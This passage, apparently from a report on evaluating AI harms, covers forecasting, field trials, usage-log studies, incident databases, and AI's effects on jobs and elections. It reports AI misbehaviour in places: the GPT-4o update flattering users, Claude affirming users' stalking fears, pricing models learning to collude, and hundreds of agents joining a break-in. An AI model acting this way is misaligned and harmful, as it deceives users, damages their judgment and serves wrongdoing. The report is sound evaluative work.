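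### Asking experts

In a scenario exercise, people work through an imagined sequence of events, often with each playing a role such as minister, newspaper editor or AI company. They can draw on knowledge that nobody has put into a simulation, and can discover dependencies, for instance that the ministry and the newspaper would both rely on the same company to tell them whether a video was real. The exercise provides little evidence of how likely the events are, because the organisers chose them.

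Structured surveys collect many experts' opinions. Often the experts answer separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Averaging the answers cancels out individual mistakes, but not mistakes the experts share because they trained in the same field and read the same papers.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose that experts work together to map causes and effects, then use the maps to find early warning signs, or "canaries", named after the birds miners once used to detect gas. One of their subjects is the harm language models could do to political systems.

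A simple map of this kind might run from cheap, convincing text in a local dialect, to fake local news sites, to voters who no longer know which local news to believe. Another arrow might run from the closure of real local newspapers to the fake sites, so the closures would be worth watching too, though they have nothing to do with the model. A point that several paths to harm pass through is an especially useful warning sign. However, the map depends on what its makers thought of, and each arrow represents a cause they believed in, which may not exist.

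### How to score a forecast

Forecasting panels ask for probabilities, which makes it possible to check their members' records. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

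Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 90% would raise it to 0.25, which is worse.

Scoring forecasts works poorly for rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores (squared errors) are 0.0001 and 0.0025. The scores barely differ, though a government might spend five times as much on prevention if it believed the second forecaster. Finding out which forecaster was better would take hundreds of similar questions, and there may not be that many similar catastrophes to ask about.

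Many predictions can't be scored. In 2020 the economist Timo Klein wrote that advances in AI might remove the practical obstacles to collusion by pricing programs "sooner than we might expect". Fish and colleagues say their experiment confirms this. But Klein gave no date or probability, so it is unclear what result would have proved him wrong.

Two of the trials described earlier, one with experienced programmers and one with laboratory novices, produced forecasts that researchers could check. In both, the experts overestimated how much AI would help.

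But in the laboratory trial, they also expected nearly twice as many novices to succeed without AI as actually did. So part of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners, not from misjudging AI. Two trials are too few to establish a general bias, and both lasted months at most. Forecasts about whole professions take much longer to check.

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

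Enough time has passed to check one such forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The prediction was based on rapid progress in image recognition, and software did become good at finding many kinds of abnormality. But by 2025 the United States was training more radiologists than before, and hospitals were short of them. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

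He predicted both what AI could do and what hospitals would do, but the second prediction does not follow from the first. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Many AI tools detect one condition, while a radiologist is expected to notice anything unusual in the scan. Regulators approve tools for particular uses, and hospitals still want a doctor to take legal responsibility for the report. Insurers have long paid for a doctor's reading. Demand for scans also kept growing.

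These factors worked together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Two of them could be enough to keep demand for radiologists from falling, as an invented example shows. If reading scans takes up 40% of radiologists' time and AI halves it, the work per scan falls by 20%. If the number of scans then rises by 25%, hospitals need as many radiologists as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

The forecast went wrong on facts about hospitals, so a better test of image reading would not have corrected it. Anyone could have learned those facts in 2016 by asking radiologists how they spent the day. Radiologists' jobs could still become less secure if software writes full reports or liability rules change, and other jobs with fewer such protections may not hold up as well.

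### Asking the people affected

Radiologists had an obvious interest in whether AI would replace them, which is one reason to be cautious about asking people that question. But people who work in an institution or depend on it often know how it could fail. Wallach and colleagues' example of disabled people who object to being called "inspirational" suggests such people may also name harms experts would overlook.

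Users and professionals sometimes agree. In Kempermann and colleagues' survey, the personal facts that chatbot users would mention were mostly the ones that professionals thought most important, though less so for finance than for health. The survey covered facts to disclose, not possible harms, so it only hints at how much the two groups would differ on what could go wrong. It also suggests that the value of asking both groups varies by subject, and that researchers should compare their answers before assuming that either group can speak for the other.

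### From a possible mechanism to a probability

A simulation can show that a mechanism works under stated conditions. These experiments showed that pricing programs can learn to collude without an agreement, and that models from competing companies can make the same mistakes. There had been reasonable doubt about both. Such results give regulators something specific to look for, and they can come years before anyone is harmed.

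Simulations do not give the probability of harm. GPT-5.2's prices averaged well above the competitive level over 21 runs, but those runs are not a sample of real markets. To estimate how much shoppers will overpay, a regulator would need to know how many markets have only a few sellers, how many of those sellers let a language model set their prices, what instructions they give it, and how quickly a cheaper competitor could enter. Expert forecasts can provisionally supply some of this information, with the errors described above. The rest has to come from watching what firms and customers do once the models are in use.

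## Observation after release: field trials, usage records and incident reports

Even a long series of tests covers far fewer conversations than ordinary use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent test conversations and none fails. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level the developer can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If each of them had one such conversation a week, that rate would produce 360,000 failures a week.

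The true number of failures a week could be far lower. But lowering the upper limit to one a week would take about 3.6 billion test conversations without a failure, three times as many conversations as users have in a week. Only ordinary use provides a large enough sample for very rare failures.

The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives several reasons why they may not. People find unplanned uses for a system and change their behaviour in response to what it tells them. A deployed product also often combines several models with data sources that change over time. These differences can produce failures that are common in use but absent from the tests.

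### An eye test in poorly lit clinics

Google developed a system that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was about as accurate as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed what happened when nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used it with patients (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

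Few of the clinics had a room that the nurses could darken, so many photographs came out badly. The system rejected poor photographs, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838. The nurses had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even if they saw no sign of disease. Some photographs took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over slow connections. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long journey and time off work.

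In these clinics, rejecting unclear photographs sent some patients on journeys they did not need, although a test of the model would probably have counted this caution in the model's favour. The researchers found the problem by watching and interviewing nurses, and later had specialists review the rejected photographs before anyone travelled. Observation and interviews are a good way to learn why a system works poorly, but they do not measure whether patients' eyesight ended up better or worse.

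### Three ways to test a meal planner

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to include realistic use in a formal evaluation through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to a pilot, described in a paper of the same name (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications had to discuss TV series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips. These tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. Spoilers, for instance, stood for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

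NIST tested the applications in three ways:

1. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe that takes account of a nut allergy.
2. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to include an allergen.
3. In field testing, people used the application for a goal of their own, such as planning a meal they might want to eat. They could talk to it for as long as they liked, and then they filled in a questionnaire.

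Expert annotators judged the conversations from all three. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined those judgements with the testers' own answers to score three of the applications from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk of invalid or unreliable output.

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
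| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application used a different model for a different task, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The travel planner and the TV guide looked safer with fixed prompts than with people, while the meal planner looked much riskier.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Field testers may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model may perform badly on automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The detailed scores from NIST (2025) suggest that the first explanation explains only part of the difference. Annotators also scored the field conversations, giving them 3.56. That is worse than the field testers' own 2.03, but much better than the 6.30 that annotators gave the scripted conversations.

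The TV guide shows another way users and experts can differ. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, yet annotators found that it had broken the rules in some field conversations. Both could be right, because the guide also broke the rules when it withheld permitted information. A viewer may also not recognise a spoiler for an episode they haven't seen.

The pilot was too small to support firm conclusions. NIST expects field testing to show how often an application does good or harm, and for whom, when there are many interactions to study, but these scores drew on the perceptions of only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues used the worst of an application's three results as its overall score, so a handful of hamburger prompts determined the meal planner's high score. They warn against using the scores to rank models.

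Larger exercises are possible. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled in a public red-teaming event linked to the pilot and open to any adult living in the United States. *Reality Check* (2025) envisages field tests with thousands of people, whose varied prompts would be hard to anticipate, so a model would be less likely to have seen the questions in training.

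Field testers still follow instructions and know they are in a test. NIST used a questionnaire to ask its testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it or whether it made them ill. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes following the same people through repeated tasks, which could reveal effects that build up with use.

### Studying private conversations at scale

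Companies that run chatbots already hold records of what people do with them outside any test. The conversations can contain medical details, family quarrels and trade secrets, and there are far too many for employees to read. Anthropic therefore built a tool, Clio, that uses language models to report what many people are doing without showing any one person's conversation. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which does something similar for web searches. It works roughly like this:

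1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. The tool discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A model writes a summary of each remaining group.
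5. Another model rates the summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, to catch identifying details that have slipped through.

An analyst might learn that several thousand people had asked for help with a break-up message, but not who they were or what they wrote. None of these steps guarantees privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, says only that Clio "attempts to protect privacy".

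The third step also has a drawback for risk assessment. If a new kind of harm has affected only 30 people, the tool may discard the group that would have revealed it. Researchers who already know which harm they are looking for can avoid this by having a model check every conversation for it and counting the results.

### How often a chatbot leads people astray

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: by giving them false beliefs, by replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or by leading them to act against their own values.

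The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient relying on a doctor to explain the patient's own health. The patient could be harmed, but a good doctor does not misuse that reliance. The researchers also counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the chatbot wrote.

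The table gives some of the rates, and what they would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| | Share of conversations | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

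In some of the severe cases, Claude told users they were right to think relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. Some people then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

The potential for disempowerment varied greatly by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all use, which kept the overall rate low.

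These figures are less precise than they look. A language model graded the conversations on four levels from none to severe, and over 95% of its grades in a validation set fell within one level of a human's. By that standard, a grade of moderate for a severe case counts as agreement. Even a small error rate can also distort the count of something rare. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as showing signs of false beliefs, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about as high as the one reported.

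Other errors push the figures down. The first screening step lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably too low. They also caution that the method gives a broad picture, not a definitive measurement.

The records have no control group either. Some of the people who regretted a message might have sent an equally bad one on a friend's advice. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person's growing dependence over several months.

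Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. This may mean the problem is getting worse. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharpest rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Improvements in the models could also have contributed, because if the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would leave ratings to complain, and conversations about personal troubles would make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

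Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false. They gave a thumbs-up less often than average when they had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

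When developers train models on such ratings, the models can learn to flatter users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened.

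The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of ChatGPT users who were given it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impressions. It later said this was the wrong decision.

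Within days of the update, users posted screenshots in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and, in one widely shared case, congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

A bigger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the model. People like flattery, at least at first, so the model's flattery raised its score. The experts' warning was better evidence, although nobody could quantify it.

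OpenAI thinks one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting it. Ratings need not have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. The effect of ratings may therefore depend largely on how a developer combines them with other goals.

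Sycophancy is a tendency of the model, so a test could have caught it before release if someone had included one. OpenAI said it would add such tests. Observation after release can therefore improve evaluation, though in this case the update had already reached ChatGPT's users.

### Incidents and the missing denominator

The flattery was easy to notice, and hundreds of millions of people were using the product. Less obvious failures may become known only when a journalist, a court or a victim describes them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects such cases. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors check it and group it with others about the same event.

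Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, although some laws now require them to report the most serious cases. They also think the rise shows that safety work is falling further behind deployment. The counts alone cannot establish this, because

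reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

A rise in any of the three factors increases the number of reports. In the invented example below, reports quadruple while the risk per conversation halves.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Harm per conversation | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Harms | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% |
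| Reports | 20 | 80 |

The product has become safer to use, but it now harms twice as many people in total, so a user and a health minister could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same table.

Nobody knows how many times AI systems are used, so the incident counts can't be converted into a rate of incidents per use. Recorded incidents rose about 2.4 times from 2023 to 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose about eightfold over roughly the same period, from around 100 million to more than 800 million, but they are not the right denominator because the incidents also involve driverless cars, facial recognition and many other systems. A company that knows how often people use one product could calculate a rate for that product if it also knew what share of harms it hears about.

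An incident report can be valuable even when no one knows how often the system was used. In December 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. This one case shows that the failure can happen, and testers can then check other assistants for it. Williams and Scurrell sort incidents by the age of the people affected, and argue that developers test for a typical adult while many users are children or elderly. Their examples support this, but they chose the cases to illustrate each stage of life, so the collection can't show which age group faces the greatest risk.

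Incident investigations can also reveal how AI systems behave together. In the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents interacted and about 700 took part, according to METR. Testing a single agent would not have shown this interaction.

### What each source misses, and who controls it

The three sources have different weaknesses, so one can sometimes make up for another.

| | Field trials | Usage records | Incident reports |
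|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months to organise and run | Days, once the tools exist | Hours to years, depending on when someone notices |
| Coverage | Tens to thousands of people doing chosen tasks | Millions of conversations with one company's product | Any AI system, but only harms that someone noticed and reported |
| Main bias | Volunteers know that researchers are watching | Events outside the conversation are invisible | Dramatic cases attract more attention than slow or ordinary ones |
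| Control of the data | The organisers and their sponsors | The company that runs the product | Often public, but companies keep the technical details |

A screenshot on social media may be the first sign of a problem. The developer can then search its records to estimate how common the problem is, and a field trial can help explain why people respond as they do. This works only if the developer keeps usable records and looks at them. According to research that Williams and Scurrell cite, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US medicines regulator have a plan for monitoring after release.

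Who controls the data matters most for usage records. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a company's own teams can usually see everything, while outside researchers and users can only try inputs and see the outputs. Sharma and colleagues published findings that reflect badly on Anthropic's own product, which counts in their favour, but no outsider can repeat their analysis on the same conversations. Sharma and colleagues did release their prompts and grading rules so that other companies could run the same study on their own users' conversations.

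Governments can also withhold results. In October 2024, as part of the ARIA programme, people spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but the results were not published, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues later described the event's design without naming the government partner.

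Even open data may not settle a dispute. COMPAS is a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues explain that both claims could be true of the same records because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

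### Places and languages with few observers

Some deployments have hardly any of these sources. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They found no fully published audits for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

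The paper comes from Eticas, an organisation that carries out such audits and wants funders to require more of them, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The paper's count also covers only published work. Eticas itself audited a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children, which had scored 3.9 million of them, and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. The report Eticas delivered in March 2020 was never published. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access.

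Language barriers can also keep incidents from being recorded. Digital Trends, drawing on reporting by Rest of World, describes translation software that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. A patient who reads only the translation may be unable to tell that it is wrong. If someone does complain, the story may appear in a language that the editors of an incident database cannot read. A country may therefore have few recorded incidents because its systems are safe or because nobody reports on them.

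Field trials can fill part of this gap. In late 2024, Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise on cultural and linguistic bias with people from nine Asia-Pacific countries. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced both findings and data for new tests.

Usage records could cover many more languages, since a chatbot company has conversations in every language its customers use. But the model that summarises and grades those conversations may misread Tigrinya for the same reason the chatbot does, so the company would need fluent speakers to check a sample.

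## Statistics on jobs and elections: can a society-wide effect be traced to AI?

Usage records and incident reports describe particular conversations and failures, so they can't show whether AI has made it harder for graduates to find work or changed who won an election. National statistics cover the people those sources miss, but they record changes without identifying the causes.

### One economy, one history

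The effect of AI on employment is the difference between two numbers:

effect = employment with AI − employment without AI

Statistical agencies can measure employment, but researchers have to estimate what it would have been without AI. This is harder when several things change at once. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. US interest rates had started to rise that March, many employers had recently moved to remote work, and students whose education the pandemic had disrupted were beginning to look for jobs. Any of these could explain why young people found less work afterwards.

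Nobody can randomly assign half an economy to do without AI. The usual substitute is to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. In this invented example, a country has 2,000 young workers:

| Occupations | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Less exposed | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

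If the more exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have 1,100 young workers. They have 900, which is 18% fewer. The comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. But the 18% measures the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and if AI left the less exposed group alone. The same figures fit at least three histories:

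| What would have happened without AI | More exposed | Less exposed | Total jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups grow by 10% | 1,100 | 1,100 | 200 |
| Neither group grows | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The more exposed group shrinks anyway | 900 | 1,100 | 0 |

In the second history, AI moved 100 people from one group to the other. They may like their new work less, but total employment is the same. In the third, AI had no effect. Researchers can check for the third history by looking at the years before AI arrived, and for the second by looking at total employment, but neither check is conclusive.

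### A 19% gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this comparison with records from ADP, a US payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

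The 19% gap for these young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, not dismissals. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. Some young people may have taken different jobs, as in the second history, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since employment grew in every older age group over the same period. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

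They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. But two patterns point towards AI. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and does not appear where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. The gap has also kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked.

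Other results make the size of any AI effect uncertain. During the pandemic, the occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, of which 13 reversed that gain and 17 remain unexplained.

Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 points between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, and by 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Part of the gap may come from something other than AI that hurt graduate jobs in general. But language models are also good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so education may be part of how AI affects employment. In that case, the adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

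The payroll sample may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations, while a large government survey shows a gap of 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sets of results are close for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain part of the difference. The evidence for a decline in exposed office jobs is therefore fairly good, but it does not support applying the 19% figure to all young workers.

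Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the view that the payroll figures are an early sign of AI's effects. One rival explanation is higher interest rates. The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, but their measure relies mostly on industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on office work.

### The case for remote work

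Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. New employees need supervision and learn partly by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home. Firms that adopt remote work may therefore prefer experienced people.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested whether a fall in junior hiring could be traced to AI, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote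 work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Separating the effect of AI from that of remote work depends on occupations that score high on one and low on the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but work on site. Family therapists can work remotely, but a language model can do relatively little of their job. Employment should be weakening among young tellers if AI is responsible, and among young therapists if remote work is. But there are few such occupations. In the payroll study, only two occupations that people can do remotely are among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI.

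Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, even among jobs that cannot be done from home. Adjusting for remote work reduced their estimate only from about 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and job advertisements. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

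The timing supports Lambert and Schindler, at least for the first part of the decline. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Deming, 2026) points out that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. AI cannot have caused that part, though it may have added to the decline later. A New York Fed analysis also links higher unemployment among young graduates to remote work rather than AI, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

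Government records also show the decline, but they don't establish its cause. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US administrative data linking employers to their workers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. The immediate drop is hard to explain by AI use, because few firms were using AI that early. Only 3.7% of US firms reported using it in September 2023, ten months after the release, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, but the drop may also have had another cause.

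### No spike in graduate unemployment

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly US household survey and found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have jumped that summer, when a new class entered the job market and many more firms were using AI.

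The official rate counts only people actively looking for work, so the researchers also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly in 2026 either. A small effect, such as an extra half a point, could still have gone unnoticed, because average summer unemployment among graduates has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

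This result and the 19% gap come from studies that measure different things, though commentators often set them against each other. For example, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is employed, so she does not raise the unemployment rate. In the payroll study, she would be missing from an exposed occupation and, if her employer were in the sample, would add to employment in a less exposed one.

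| | What it measures | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number employed in exposed occupations, relative to others | US workers aged 22 to 25, to June 2026 | 19% gap |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires | Four countries, to 2025 | Remote work predicts the fall better than AI does |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment rate | US graduates aged 22 to 25, to August 2026 | No significant rise |

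The first two studies conflict over whether AI exposure predicts less junior hiring after accounting for remote work. The third is compatible with either, and is mainly evidence against the stronger claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment among graduates.

Research outside the United States is also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues (2026), which found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior positions than for senior ones. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of who used AI to official employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler, Humlum and Vestergaard's study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after the release. The study is valuable because it measured AI use directly, though two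 years may have been too short for effects to appear.

It is also hard to isolate AI's effect by surveying employers. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 about how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Among firms with falling revenue, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms may be more eager to replace people with AI, or their managers may be attributing to AI some of the cuts they would make anyway.

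### Much more code, slightly more software

The choice of what to count also affects claims about AI's benefits. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers knew when each developer started using AI tools, and compared that developer with a similar one from a year earlier.

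Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. The researchers also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues think the human steps after writing code, such as reviewing it, limit how much AI speeds up releases. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing the code and six for reviewing, testing and launching it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the release takes 6.4 days, so the team can make 56% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the increase would be only 67%. Similarly, radiologists kept their jobs because reading scans was only part of their work.

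An economist who counted code changes would therefore greatly overstate how much more software people get. Counting releases also has drawbacks. The study excludes software that companies build for their own use and measures quality only indirectly. New apps may need more than three months to find users.

### The deepfakes of 2024

Researchers studying elections have the same difficulty tracing effects to AI, and they have less data, since a country may hold only one national election in several years. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. More people were due to vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, and AI tools could now imitate a candidate's voice cheaply. Also that January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice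 to discourage them from voting in the state's primary.

Later counts showed far less AI deception than many people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK's general election, and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that in most of the deceptive cases, people could have made the content cheaply without AI.

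These counts are good evidence against the prediction that fake images and recordings would flood the 2024 elections, but much weaker evidence that AI had no effect. They include only what somebody noticed and recognised as AI-made. A fake recording is recognisable once a candidate denies it, but a campaign message written by a language model looks like any other message, and nobody counts what people send each other privately. AI can also persuade people without fakes. In the trials described earlier, models changed people's views on policy by making many factual claims in an ordinary conversation.

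Deepfakes can also do harm without being used, because knowing they exist makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. A count of deepfakes would not include this case, since the photograph was real.

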